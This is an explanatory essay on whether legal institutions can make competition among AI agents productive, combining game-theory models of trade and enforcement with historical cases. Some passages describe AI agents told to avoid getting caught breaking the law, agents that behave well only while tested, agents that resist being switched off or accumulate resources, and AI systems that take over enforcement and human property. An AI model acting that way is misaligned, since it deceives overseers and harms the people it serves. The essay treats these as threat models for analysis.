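# Whether property rights and legal institutions can make competition among AI agents productive

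## The question and the ideas it rests on

Property rights, contracts and courts let people trade with strangers they have no reason to trust. Each side pursues its own interest, and the law makes cheating unprofitable often enough for markets to work. Companies now sell AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal through many actions, such as buying, selling or negotiating. These agents can compete with one another as well as with people. Economists, lawyers and AI researchers disagree about whether existing legal institutions would make that competition productive, and much of the disagreement is about who could punish an AI agent, or its owner, for breaking the rules.

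### A trade between two agents

Suppose a bakery's AI agent buys flour from a mill's AI agent. The flour is worth $5,000 to the bakery and costs the mill $3,000 to produce, so at a price of $4,000 each business gains $1,000. Economists call such a trade positive-sum because it leaves the parties better off in total. Once the agents agree on the price, the mill has to ship and the bakery has to pay on the same morning. The mill's agent could load last year's flour, which has weevils in it, and the bakery's agent could send a payment and cancel it once the lorry has left. Either agent might cheat without malice, because its owner asked for the best possible margin and forgot to rule out fraud.

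Human traders face the same temptation, and the law limits it through property rights, contracts and enforcement. A property right is a claim to use a thing, exclude others from it and transfer it, with some means of making others respect the claim. The mill owns the flour until the sale, so the bakery cannot simply take it. A contract is an exchange of promises that a court will hold the parties to, such as the mill's promise to deliver sound flour on Tuesday and the bakery's promise to pay $4,000 for it. Enforcement means detecting a breach, identifying who committed it and imposing a loss or a remedy, as when a judge finds that the mill shipped flour infested with weevils and orders a refund. Enforcement power is the practical ability to impose sanctions, as distinct from the legal authority to do so. A judge with that authority still lacks enforcement power if the bailiffs cannot reach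 the mill's bank account.

*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) points out that even voluntary trade depends on property law, contract law and agency law (the rules on when someone acting for you can legally bind you). Humans created these laws for their own use. A firm has to register with a state before it can sue or be sued in that state's courts, but in 2025 Hadfield and Koh found no comparable system for identifying and registering AI agents.

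A bargain that both sides honour can still do harm. An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction, such as the neighbours woken by the flour lorry. A race to the bottom is competition in which each party lowers a standard to keep up with the others, until all are worse off or outsiders suffer. For example, one mill stops testing for mould so that it can charge less, and its rivals soon do the same.

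AI agents may also set off a race among owners to send the toughest negotiator. Economists have understood since Thomas Schelling's work in 1960 that a negotiator can gain by sending a delegate who is less desperate to settle. Nobody can change a human delegate's temperament much, but an owner can, at least in principle, choose an AI agent's preferences quite freely. Hadfield and Koh warn that this freedom could destroy the gains from trade. If the bakery and the mill both choose agents that would rather walk away than concede, the bakery doesn't get the flour and the two businesses lose the $2,000 they would have gained together. A court would have nothing to enforce, because neither side has stolen anything or broken a contract.

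### Why honest trade needs something behind it

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In game theory, a single flour trade between the mill and the bakery is a prisoner's dilemma. Each party does better by cheating, whatever the other does, yet both do worse when both cheat than when both keep their word. Shipping weevil-infested flour earns the mill the most if the bakery pays, and lets the mill keep its good flour if the bakery cancels. The bakery's agent can reason the same way.

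A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no party can gain by changing its own choice alone. Everyone driving on the left is an example. In the one-morning flour trade, the only equilibrium is for both agents to cheat, although both owners would prefer that both agents trade honestly. Enforcement can change the equilibrium. Once the expected penalty exceeds the gain from cheating, an agent that seeks only its owner's profit will ship good flour.

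Trade can also stay honest without courts when the same parties deal with each other repeatedly, because each can punish the other's cheating later. If a mill ships flour with weevils this week, it loses the bakery's order for every week after. In such a repeated game, honest trade can be an equilibrium, provided that both sides care enough about later weeks and neither knows which week will be the last. Reputation can extend this to strangers, but it needs records, and AI agents might be able to erase or falsify theirs. Hadfield and Koh cite a 2025 model by Pei in which manipulation of records always breaks cooperation among long-lived players, while players with medium lifespans can sometimes sustain it.

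AI agents also have a way out of the dilemma that humans lack, because programs can read each other's source code. Tennenholtz proved in 2004 that this can make cooperation an equilibrium even when the parties meet only once. Each owner submits a program that keeps the bargain if the other program is identical to it, and cheats otherwise. If one owner secretly rewrote their program to cheat, the two programs would differ and the other would cheat too. Real businesses would find this hard to arrange, because each side must be sure that the code on display is the code that will run, and rivals would have to reveal the instructions they gave their agents.

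### Who owns, and who punishes

People who argue about property rights for an economy of AI agents often have different arrangements in mind. The flour trade can be set up in three ways.

As described so far, the agents act for human owners. The flour, the money and the debts belong to the bakery and the mill, and a court that finds fraud takes the money from one of them. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes trading algorithms on financial exchanges as forming a society of firms, not of agents, because the algorithms rigidly carry out strategies that the firms have programmed. Greater autonomy makes it harder to hold owners liable for what their agents do. Few legal systems hold people liable for what they could neither foresee nor control, and an instruction such as "go make $1 million", Hadfield and Koh's example, leaves much unforeseen.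 Still, the party with something to lose is a human or a human company.

AI systems could also hold rights of their own under human courts, so that the mill's agent, for example, would own the flour it sells. A legal person is an entity that can hold rights and owe duties in its own name, such as a human or a company. An AI system with that status could have private law rights, which are the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm. If the mill's agent shipped flour with weevils in it, the bakery would sue the agent itself. Hadfield and Koh compare this route to the emergence of the corporation, another artificial party to trade, and note that the AI system would need assets in its own name and under its control that a court could seize. Some scholars go further and argue that such rights would give AI systems a reason to keep the peace with humans. Every version relies on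 judges and bailiffs who answer to people.

If those are taken away too, AI systems run enforcement. They detect the weevils, decide the case and freeze the account. Humans may still hold legal title to the bakery, the mill and even the courthouse, but the value of that title then depends on whether the AI systems keep honouring it, because they control enforcement.

Evidence about one of these arrangements may be of very little use in understanding another. For example, an experiment might show that agents trading for human owners respond to fines, but that would not establish how an AI system behaves when it collects the fines.

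### Why competition makes the question pressing

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gives the best-known argument that it will not be enough for owners to build honest agents. He starts by observing that natural selection can happen without DNA, wherever three conditions set out by the biologist Richard Lewontin hold: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI agents meet all three, because firms adapt agents to different jobs, developers build new agents out of old ones, and customers and competitors copy whatever works.

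Some traits that help an AI agent spread are good for people, such as accuracy. But an agent can also spread because it merely appears useful, because its owner finds it awkward to switch off, or because it is good at acquiring resources. Hendrycks calls such traits selfish, by which he means any behaviour that helps an agent propagate at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. He applies the word even to AI systems that are generous to one another and indifferent to humans. Thriving, positive-sum trade among AI agents would therefore not by itself resolve his concern, because humans could be excluded from it and bear its externalities.

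In his most useful example, one company tells its agent never to break the law, while a competitor tells its agent not to get caught, or to risk getting caught when the fines do not exceed the profits. The competitor's agent has every option the law-abiding agent has, as well as illegal ones, so it should earn more over many deals. Other companies will then copy it, creating a race to the bottom in obedience to the law.

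In the same example, if the expected fine exceeds the profit, the extra options are worth nothing, so the honest company loses nothing by its scruples. What selection favours therefore depends on how well the law is enforced. Hendrycks replies that punishment suppresses selfish behaviour without removing the capacity for it. Volkswagen fitted cars with software that cut emissions during official tests and let them rise on the road, and an AI agent that can recognise a test could similarly behave well only while being tested. That is a serious problem for anyone who wants AI systems with good motives. It is less serious for commerce, which can work without honest merchants as long as they expect the law to catch them. Commerce would be in trouble if AI agents became better at hiding breaches than courts are at finding them.

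Hendrycks himself treats the strength of this selection as the open question. Selection is stronger when agents are more numerous and varied, adapt faster and compete more intensely. The amount of paid work agents can do is a rough gauge of the pressure to adopt them. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects, in fields from architecture to video animation, at least as well as a commissioned professional. Its 240 projects represent more than 6,000 hours of work worth over $140,000, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. When Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues (2025) introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. A later update from the Center for AI Safety, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5.

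That is a steep rise, but more than four in five projects are still not completed. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested the two leading models of October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, on tasks from the daily work of the research organisation Epoch AI. The models scored 65% on average. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two newer ones in the title, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees.

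The remaining gap matters for Hendrycks's view of cooperation. He accepts that self-interested parties cooperate when each expects something back, and he expects AI systems to do so among themselves. He thinks they will cooperate with humans only while humans have something to offer. If he is right, AI systems will have less commercial reason to deal fairly with humans as scores like these rise, and fair dealing will depend more on enforcement.

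### Whether institutions could counter the selection

Hendrycks counts institutions among the more promising remedies, alongside better training objectives and tools for inspecting what goes on inside an AI system, but he thinks none of these is sufficient alone. He wants governments to regulate AI roughly as they regulate aviation, though before accidents happen rather than after, and he cites arms-control treaties as evidence that rival states can agree on limits. He also observes that laws "matter little when there is no one to enforce them".

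For enforcement against an AI system that has already turned harmful, his main proposal is what he calls an AI Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes's name for a collective with a monopoly on legitimate force. Many AI systems with differing goals, helped by humans, would band together to stop any one of them from seizing too much control. The model is the way human groups have long united against would-be tyrants. This is a proposal for AI systems to share in running enforcement, and Hendrycks is frank about its weaknesses:

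- It fails if one AI system is stronger than all the rest combined, and power tends to concentrate.
- The members could act together against humans, so the coalition must not become fully independent of people.
- Keeping it dependent is hard when humans have little to offer. Designers could make the AI systems' own functioning depend on human wellbeing, but he expects selection to find a way around that eventually.

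He advises against granting AI systems any rights for the next several decades, because rights would limit people's ability to influence which AI systems spread. He also urges companies and countries to cooperate on an unprecedented scale to eliminate the competitive pressure itself. He would prefer much less competition among AI agents, unlike those who hope that property and contract will make it productive.

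The underlying argument is open to question. A post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), complained that Hendrycks relies on verbal arguments when both evolutionary biology and economics could supply a formal model. The complaint is fair, because his paper invokes the mathematics of selection but never calculates how strong the pressure would be or what penalty would offset it. *The Selfish Machine*, a reply to Hendrycks, argues that people with foresight choose which AI systems to keep, and may choose docile and obedient ones, much as breeders did with domestic animals. Even a ruthless market therefore need not favour selfishness. The reply agrees with Hendrycks, however, that superintelligent AI systems reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger.

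Hadfield and Koh describe a formal model by Ely and Szentes (2023) that bears on this dispute. In the model, machines can make either goods for humans or more machines, and some are mutants that multiply faster than they should. If buyers cannot perfectly distinguish mutants from sound machines, the mutants take over in every stable equilibrium, and human consumption falls to zero. The result is extreme and the economy is stylised, but the model shows more exactly than Hendrycks does where human selection can fail. The kind of selection *The Selfish Machine* relies on works only if people can tell which machines to reject, and prices alone do not give them enough information to do so.

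## Models of trade, theft and enforcement

Simple economic models can calculate how much enforcement it takes to make law-breaking unprofitable, which Hendrycks's argument leaves out. Their numbers are invented, so they cannot predict how a real market of AI agents would behave, but they can show what must be true for honest trade to be the profitable choice.

### A sale with and without a court

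Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, describe a sale between a buyer and a seller who each care only about their own payoff. The authors, a law professor and a philosopher, use the game to argue that AI systems should have contract rights, but it works the same way for humans, companies and AI agents. The seller values the goods at 1 and the buyer values them at 6, so a sale at a price of 3 leaves each party with 3. The payoffs are as follows, with the buyer's first:

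| What the parties do | Without a court | With a court |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer pays, seller delivers | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Buyer keeps the money, seller delivers | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Buyer pays, seller keeps the goods | 0, 5 | 2, 2 |
| Buyer keeps the money, seller keeps the goods | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Without a court, this is the same prisoner's dilemma as the flour trade. The buyer does better by keeping the money whether the seller delivers (5 instead of 3) or not (1 instead of 0). The seller faces the same incentives, so both cheat and each ends with 1. The sale would have raised their combined payoff from 2 to 6, but parties who foresee the cheating won't negotiate. They can sometimes avoid the problem by exchanging the goods and the money at the same moment, but that rules out credit, goods made to order and most other business.

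A court changes the payoffs for cheating. If the seller delivers and the buyer keeps the money, the seller can sue. The judge usually orders the buyer to pay the agreed price, and after the costs of the lawsuit each party ends up with a payoff of 2. The buyer now does better by paying, whether or not the seller delivers. Paying gives the buyer 3 instead of 2 if the seller delivers, and 2 instead of 1 if the seller does not. Likewise, the seller does better by delivering, whether or not the buyer pays. So both keep the agreement and nobody sues, even though both are as selfish as before.

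### How likely and how costly a penalty must be

This court catches every breach, which no real court does. When some breaches escape, the threat of a sanction deters a breach only if the chance of the sanction multiplied by the offender's loss from it exceeds the gain from the breach. In Salib and Goldstein's game, cheating a party that performs raises the cheat's payoff by 2 (from 3 to 5), and a judgment lowers it by 3 (from 5 to 2). The court therefore has to catch more than two in three breaches to deter cheating.

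Suppose the mill from the earlier example can save $3,000 by shipping worthless old flour, and a court would make it refund the $4,000 price. If the bakery can prove its case only half the time, the mill's expected loss is $2,000, so cheating is profitable. Cheating would become unprofitable if the law raised the penalty above $6,000, or if the bakery could prove fraud in more than three cases out of four. Ordinary contract damages only compensate the victim, so they can deter too little when some breaches go unproven.

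Raising the penalty stops adding deterrence once it exceeds what the offender owns, because a court cannot take more than that. If the mill's company has $2,000 left when the judgment arrives, it can lose no more than that, so a gain of $3,000 outweighs the penalty even if detection is certain. Lawyers call such an offender judgment-proof. The economist Steven Shavell analysed the problem in 1986.

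Human owners who have an agent trade for them can shield their own money by putting the agent in a company that has none. Sanctions can deter an AI system with rights of its own only if it cares about losing what it owns. AI systems that ran enforcement could ensure that they were never sanctioned themselves.

### Trade that polices itself

The same game shows how much the parties must value later weeks for repeated dealing to replace a court. Suppose they play it every week without a court, and a single breach ends their trade for good. Let d be the discount factor, the value today of one unit of payoff next week. It is below 1 because people prefer money sooner and because next week's trade may never happen.

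A party that always performs earns 3 every week:

3 + 3d + 3d² + … = 3/(1 − d)

A party that cheats earns 5 once, and then 1 every week:

5 + d + d² + … = 5 + d/(1 − d)

Performing is at least as good as cheating when 3/(1 − d) ≥ 5 + d/(1 − d). Multiplying both sides by 1 − d gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4d, so d must be at least 0.5. A week's interest is tiny, so d is roughly the chance that the bakery and the mill will still be doing business with each other next week, and that chance needs to be only about one half.

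The relationship has to be open-ended, as Salib and Goldstein note. If both parties know that week 52 is the last, each will cheat that week, because there is no later trade to lose. Since both will cheat in week 52 anyway, neither has a reason to be honest in week 51, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier week.

Ending trade for good is also a harsh response to what may have been a mistake. Hadfield and Koh ask whether an agent that accidentally broke a contract should go on a permanent blacklist. A gentler rule would suspend trade for two weeks. With these payoffs, this deters cheating only if d is at least 0.62, because a cheat loses less than under a permanent ban. Suspending trade for one week never deters cheating, because the cheat gains 2 now and loses 2 a week later, and the later loss counts for less.

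AI agents may not reach even the lower threshold. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* that people can start and end AI agents at will, so the agents may lack the stable reputation that long-term reciprocity needs. If an agent has only a 40% chance of existing next week and cares only about its own payoff, its d is at most 0.4 and it does better by cheating. This is less of a problem when the agent works for a lasting business, because the bakery can refuse to deal with the mill's next agent if it can tell that the agent belongs to the mill.

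A mediocre court and a moderately lasting relationship can together deter cheating even when neither would alone. If a court catches half of all breaches, cheating yields 3.5 on average and performing yields 3, so the court alone does not deter cheating. But if a breach also ends the trade, performing is the better choice once d reaches 0.2.

### When the parties can take instead of trade

The buyer and the seller start with secure possessions, since either can refuse to trade and keep what it has. The economists Jack Hirshleifer, Stergios Skaperdas, Herschel Grossman and Minseong Kim built models in which people can also take what others produce. These models start from the observation that people who spend effort taking or guarding goods have less left for producing them. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006) survey this work in *Economics of Conflict*.

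Suppose two parties have 100 units of effort each. Each unit spent on production makes one unit of output. Effort spent on seizing makes nothing, but it increases the party's share of any output open to dispute. For an AI agent, seizing might mean using computing time to break into a rival's accounts. A share s of each party's output is secure, as in a version of the model in *Problems of Commitment in Arming and War* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2018). The parties divide the rest in proportion to what they spend on seizing, so a party that spends 30 units against the other's 10 gets three-quarters of it.

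If the parties spend g₁ and g₂ on seizing, party 1 ends with its own secure output plus its share of the contested output:

s(100 − g₁) + (1 − s)(200 − g₁ − g₂) × g₁/(g₁ + g₂)

Party 1 will keep moving effort into seizing until one more unit gains as much as it costs. The parties are alike, so in equilibrium both spend the same amount, g. Differentiating the payoff with respect to g₁, and then setting g₁ and g₂ equal to g, gives:

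(1 − s)(200 − 2g)/(4g) = s + (1 − s)/2

The left side is what party 1 gains from a slightly larger share of the contested output. The right side is what it loses by producing one unit less, which is all of that unit's secure part and half of its contested part. Solving gives g = 50(1 − s). The two parties take equal amounts from each other, so each ends with what it produced, 100 − g = 50 + 50s.

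With no secure property, each party puts 50 into seizing output and ends with 50. Securing 80% of output reduces that effort to 10 and leaves each party with 90. The effort is wasted even if the parties compare their strength and divide the contested output peacefully, because they have still used it to become strong.

They also cannot easily agree to stop. Suppose nothing is secure and each party devotes only 20 units to seizing, so that they produce 160 between them. A party that moves one more unit into seizing raises its share by about one-eightieth, or about 2 units of output, and bears only half of the one-unit loss in production. Both parties therefore keep moving units into seizing until each devotes 50 to it.

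The model takes the secure share as given and leaves out the cost of providing it. Moving from no security to 80% security raises the parties' combined payoff from 100 to 180, so they should be willing to pay up to 80 for the courts and police that provide that security.

The contest also bears on Hendrycks's question of which AI agents will spread. Suppose two parties have 100 units of resources each, one is four times as productive as the other, and all output is open to seizure. Garfinkel and Skaperdas' formulas imply that the worse producer will spend about 83 units on seizing and the better producer about 42, because the worse producer gives up less output for each unit it diverts from production. The worse producer ends up with two-thirds of the total output. If all property were secure, the better producer would have 400 units of output and the worse one 100. Firms that copied whichever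 agent earned more would therefore copy the better producer if property were secure, but would copy the worse one if all output could be seized.

In Garfinkel and Syropoulos' model, however, a party with less than a quarter of the combined resources loses as property becomes more secure. If the two parties start with 160 and 40 units, for example, the poorer one ends with 45 when half of output is secure and with 42 when 80% is. It keeps more of its own output, but it loses more than that by being less able to seize the richer party's. An AI system that owned almost nothing might be in that position, and so might humans in an economy where AI systems owned almost everything. The result assumes that both parties are equally good at seizing output, which is not safe to assume of humans and very capable AI systems.

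Patience supports honest trade in the repeated game, but it can encourage fighting in a contest. Garfinkel and Skaperdas explain that winning a fight can weaken a rival for years, so a party that cares a lot about the future may attack now even though settling would leave it better off in the short run. Garfinkel and Syropoulos found another reason to fight. If fighting damages whatever the winner takes from the loser, a poorer party has less reason to arm, and a richer party that can commit in advance to fighting may benefit from this. Making property more secure widens the range of cases in which the richer party prefers war, provided war is not too destructive overall.

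Skaperdas (1992) showed in *Cooperation, Conflict And Power In The Absence Of Property Rights* that parties without property rights need not end up in conflict, but that one may dominate the other while they cooperate. An orderly market among AI agents is therefore not proof that their rights are secure, since the order could depend on some agents being too weak to object.

### Harm to people outside the bargain

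Competition can do harm even when property is secure and a court catches every breach, because a contract protects only the people who made it. Suppose two mills compete for the bakery's order. Each has a dust filter that costs $500 to run for each load of flour and saves the neighbours $800 in cleaning and medical bills. A mill that switches its filter off can undercut its rival by up to $500, so the rival has to switch off too. Competition passes the saving on to the bakery, the mills earn no more than before, and the neighbours lose $800 per load. This race to the bottom breaks no contract, since the mills deliver every load sound and on time and the bakery pays every bill.

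The neighbours need a right of their own, such as a right to sue the mills, or a regulator that requires filters. Stricter enforcement of contracts would not help them. Some contracts harm outsiders. If the mills agreed to keep their prices high, a court that enforced the agreement would help them collude against the bakery, which is why courts generally refuse to enforce price-fixing agreements.

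In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the economist Ronald Coase described when people could solve a problem like pollution by bargaining. The law has to settle clearly who holds the right, courts have to enforce the deal, and everyone affected has to be able to bargain at no cost. For example, a mill might be able to spend $500 running a filter that prevents $800 of dust damage to its neighbours. Under Coase's conditions, the filter runs no matter who holds the right, and the law determines only who pays for it. If the neighbours have a right to clean air, the mill would have to pay them at least $800 for permission to switch the filter off, so it spends $500 on running it instead. If the mill has a right to emit dust, the neighbours can pay it $600 to run the filter, and both sides gain.

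In practice, bargaining takes time. If 200 neighbours share the $800 of harm from each load, each loses $4. Nobody will spend an afternoon negotiating over $4, and everyone would rather the others paid.

AI agents might make that negotiation cheap. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) lists the tasks that make using a market costly: learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and checking that the other side has complied. It argues that AI agents could do all of these at very low cost. An agent can hold many negotiations at once, keep them going for months, and haggle over sums too small to be worth a person's time, so two hundred agents might well bargain over $4 each.

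Easy bargaining would meet only one of Coase's conditions. The neighbours would still need the law to settle who holds the right and a court to enforce the deal. Each neighbour's agent could also understate the harm to its owner to get the others to pay for the filter. Shahidi and colleagues expect that consumers' agents may withhold information to get better prices.

Cheap transactions can also create new externalities. When AI can write a tailored cover letter for almost nothing, job seekers have reason to apply more widely, and employers struggle to find the right candidate among the extra applications. A fee can sometimes curb this kind of overuse. Cloudflare, which manages traffic for websites, now lets its customers charge AI agents for crawling their pages. Shahidi and colleagues treat the net effect on welfare as an open empirical question. They also consider only agents that act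 for people or firms, and set superintelligence aside, so their hopes for cheaper trade do not carry over to AI systems that own property or run the courts.

### Law without a central enforcer

The models so far assume a court that already has the power to punish. That power is itself worth seizing, and Salib and Goldstein concede that parties cannot credibly promise not to capture or destroy the institutions that enforce their contracts. *What is Law?* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2011) asks whether law can work without a central enforcer, as it apparently did in medieval Iceland and Gold Rush California. In later work, Hadfield and Weingast criticize most accounts of law for assuming either a government that can impose penalties or people who like to follow rules, which skips the hard part of explaining how either arises.

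Their model has one seller and two buyers, who can punish the seller only by refusing to buy for one period. Suppose two bakeries each buy a sack of flour from a mill every week. A sack sells for $100 and costs the mill $60 to supply properly, so the mill makes $40 on each honest sale. It can save $60 by cheating one bakery. If only that bakery stays away the following week, the mill loses $40, which is worth $36 today at a discount factor of 0.9, so cheating pays. If both bakeries stay away, the mill loses $80, worth $72 today, so cheating does not pay. A joint boycott would deter even a mill with no assets for a court to seize, because it takes away future sales.

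Two things could prevent the joint boycott. The bakeries may disagree about what counts as cheating. One may find flour that arrives a day late useless while the other hardly notices, and neither can predict what the other would object to. A boycott also costs the bakeries money, because buying from a mill that sometimes cheats is still profitable on average, and it is hard to see why a bakery should give up a week's profit over a wrong done to its competitor.

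Hadfield and Weingast propose resolving the disagreement through an institution that publicly classifies conduct as wrongful or not. Village elders, a merchants' guild or a supreme court can fill this role. In the model, the institution has no power to punish anyone, but it gives the bakeries and the mill a shared way to predict what will set off a boycott.

A bakery that joins a boycott loses a week's profit, but it signals that it still finds the common rules worth defending. If it keeps buying after a recognised wrong, it signals the opposite. The other bakery and the mill then expect no more joint boycotts, and the mill is free to cheat both bakeries from then on. A bakery will therefore give up the week's profit to prevent this, if the rules match its own view of wrongdoing often enough and it thinks the other bakery probably feels the same.

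The rules therefore have to be general enough to protect each bakery and stable enough that today's boycott helps predict tomorrow's. The process also has to be open, so that a bakery with an unusual grievance can get it recognised. Philosophers of law usually defend these features as matters of justice, but in this model they keep the enforcers willing to enforce.

The model proves that such an order can exist, but not that one will arise among any particular group of traders. According to a summary on the economics site Econlib, Hadfield and Weingast have since argued that even a government cannot sustain the rule of law without substantial private enforcement. AI agents might be good at such enforcement, since they could check a public list of offenders before every purchase. But a boycott fails if an offender can return under a new name. Shahidi and colleagues warn that a single party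 can already create many false identities online, and that AI agents will make this harder to detect.

Hadfield and Weingast's model of human societies also has a consequence for economies that include AI systems. The rules have to satisfy everyone whose help is needed to punish offenders, but they don't have to satisfy anyone else. If AI agents run the boycotts for human owners, the rules still have to suit people. But if AI systems owned most of the wealth and punished offenders on their own behalf, the rules would only have to suit those systems, which could keep order among themselves without treating the seizure of human property as an offence.

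## What the history of human markets shows

Historians have described merchants who policed one another much as the bakeries do in Hadfield and Weingast's model. They have also described a major market that declined after its ruler began robbing the traders, and fishing fleets that wiped out the fish they depended on without breaking any law. Outcomes in such cases depended largely on who could detect a breach, whether anyone could restrain the enforcer, and who bore the harm.

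### Merchants who boycotted cheats

In the eleventh century, Jewish merchants known as the Maghribi traders shipped goods around the Mediterranean. A merchant in Egypt would send flax to an agent in Sicily, who sold it and sent back the money. The agent could report a lower price than he had received, and the merchant, a thousand miles away, had little hope of proving it.

The economic historian Avner Greif studied the traders' letters, which survived in a Cairo synagogue. In *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (1989), he argued that the traders formed a coalition. Members hired one another as agents, passed on news of misconduct, and refused to employ anyone who had cheated a fellow member. In about 1055, for example, word spread that Abun ben Zedaka, an agent in Jerusalem, had embezzled a trader's money. Merchants as far away as Sicily stopped dealing with him until he compensated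 the victim.

In *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade* (1993), Greif argued that joining the boycott of a capable agent was in each merchant's own interest, even if the merchant had lost nothing. An agent stays honest if he earns enough that he doesn't want to lose future work. An agent whom everyone else shuns has little future work to lose, so a merchant would have to pay him more than an agent with a clean record to keep him honest.

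Edwards and Ogilvie, in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, reject this account. They found that none of Greif's examples shows that a coalition existed, and that the traders used the formal legal system to enforce agreements with their agents. Greif replied in *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders* (2008) that courts played only a marginal role in long-distance trade, and that his critics repeatedly cited legal actions unrelated to it. Edwards and Ogilvie accept that some of the traders had a network of trusted associates that helped keep agents honest, so the dispute is about how much the traders also relied on courts.

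### A judge with a record book and no bailiffs

Letters can keep traders informed about each other in a small community, but not in a market full of strangers. In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) modelled a market in which no two traders meet twice and nobody knows how a new partner behaved in the past. In their model, everyone cheats unless an institution supplies that information.

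Their solution is a judge who keeps records. A trader can pay the judge to look up a partner before a deal. If the partner then cheats, the trader can appeal only if he paid for the search first, which gives him a selfish reason to search. The judge can award damages but cannot force anyone to pay them. An unpaid judgment stays on the record, and other traders refuse to deal with anyone who has one.

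In one of their numerical examples, an honest trade earns each side 1, and cheating an honest partner earns 7. A search costs one-third, an appeal costs the victim 3, and half of any damages is lost in the transfer. The judge sets damages at 6, so the victim receives 3 and breaks even on the appeal. The cheat loses everything he gained over an honest trader.

The cheat pays because a clean record is worth as much as the damages. It lets him earn two-thirds on every later trade, after the cost of the search. If his discount factor from one trade to the next is 0.9, those trades are worth this much today:

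2/3 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 6

If he traded any less often, he would do better to ignore the judgment and leave.

The judge might also be dishonest and threaten to record a false judgment against an honest trader who refuses to pay a bribe. Milgrom and colleagues show that traders can defeat this threat if each expects that paying once will invite more demands, because they then refuse and stay away, and the judge loses his fee. In the example above, this requires a discount factor of about 0.91 instead of 0.90. Milgrom and colleagues thought it would be harder to stop a cheat from bribing the judge to hide a genuine judgment, because both of them gain and the next victim doesn't know. They did not solve that problem, and whoever ran a register of misbehaving AI agents would face the same temptation.

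The model was inspired by the Champagne fairs, the centre of European trade in the thirteenth century, which economists often cite as proof that commerce can work without a state. Edwards and Ogilvie's *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?* (2011) shows that the fairs are a poor example, because the counts of Champagne ran four tiers of public courts there. The counts also appointed the fair-wardens, who were wrongly treated as private judges in the model. By the 1260s these wardens could confiscate goods, impose fines and jail people. Merchants could take some disputes to town or church courts instead. The town courts depended on fees, so they had good reason to attract foreign traders by judging fairly.

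The counts also used boycotts. When robbers in Piacenza kidnapped Italian merchants on their way to the fairs in 1242–3, the count threatened to ban every Piacenzan merchant unless the victims received compensation. Records and boycotts let the count put pressure on people in places where his officers could not go. The historical evidence gives no example of a large market that relied on records and boycotts alone, though it does not refute the mathematics of the model.

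### Binding the ruler

The fairs made the counts of Champagne rich, so the counts protected merchants. When robbers attacked moneychangers travelling to one of the fairs in 1148, Count Thibault II complained that such crimes would ruin "my fairs". In 1285 Champagne passed to the French crown, and King Philip IV had other priorities, including a war with Flanders.

Philip IV of France arrested Italian merchants in 1291 and made them pay to go on trading. In January 1297 his officials arrested the Flemish merchants at the Lagny fair and sold their goods for his benefit. Some of them could then no longer pay their debts, so the authorities banned them from the fairs for defaulting. Edwards and Ogilvie report that tax revenue from five of the fairs fell from 8,383 livres in 1296 to 3,320 in 1298–9 and 1,760 in about 1310. They argue that rival explanations, such as the growth of Italian cloth-making,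 come too late to account for the fall, though they accept that wider European wars made it permanent. The fairs still had courts and wardens, but these worked for a ruler who was now taking merchants' property himself.

*Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) examines how England dealt with a similar problem. In 1617 James I borrowed almost £100,000 in London for one year, but the lenders waited until 1628 for their money. James and his son Charles I dismissed chief justices who ruled against them. In 1640 the government seized £130,000 in bullion that merchants had stored in the Tower of London for safety.

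Fear of losing future loans should have restrained these kings, just as fear of losing future orders restrains the mill. North and Weingast give two reasons why it often fails to restrain rulers. A king at war may lose his throne, so he cares little about later years, which means his discount factor in the repeated game collapses. A king may also find another lender. Edward I confiscated the wealth of England's Jews in the late thirteenth century, once Italian merchants were operating on a larger scale. Hendrycks fears something similar from AI systems that no longer need anything from humans.

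After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes or change the terms of a loan, and could no longer dismiss judges at will. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, and the interest rate on new long-term loans fell from 14% in the early 1690s to 3% in the 1730s. North and Weingast infer that lenders had come to trust the government, since a borrower who takes on far more debt would normally pay a higher interest rate.

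According to North and Weingast, two things kept Parliament from confiscating property as the Crown had. The Crown, Parliament and the courts could each obstruct the others. Also, an earlier Parliament had dismantled the royal machinery for seizing property in 1641, and too many interests would have opposed rebuilding it. But Parliament represented wealthy people, and the property it protected for them included enslaved people in the colonies.

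The new legal limits on the ruler were backed by force, and they worked partly because no one side held overwhelming enforcement power. Parliament's supporters had removed two kings, and North and Weingast doubt that the first revolt would have succeeded if the Crown had had a standing army like those of France and Spain. Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, points out that the settlement banned a standing army in peacetime without Parliament's consent. A king who planned to crush Parliament would have to break the law early, which would give his opponents time to organise.

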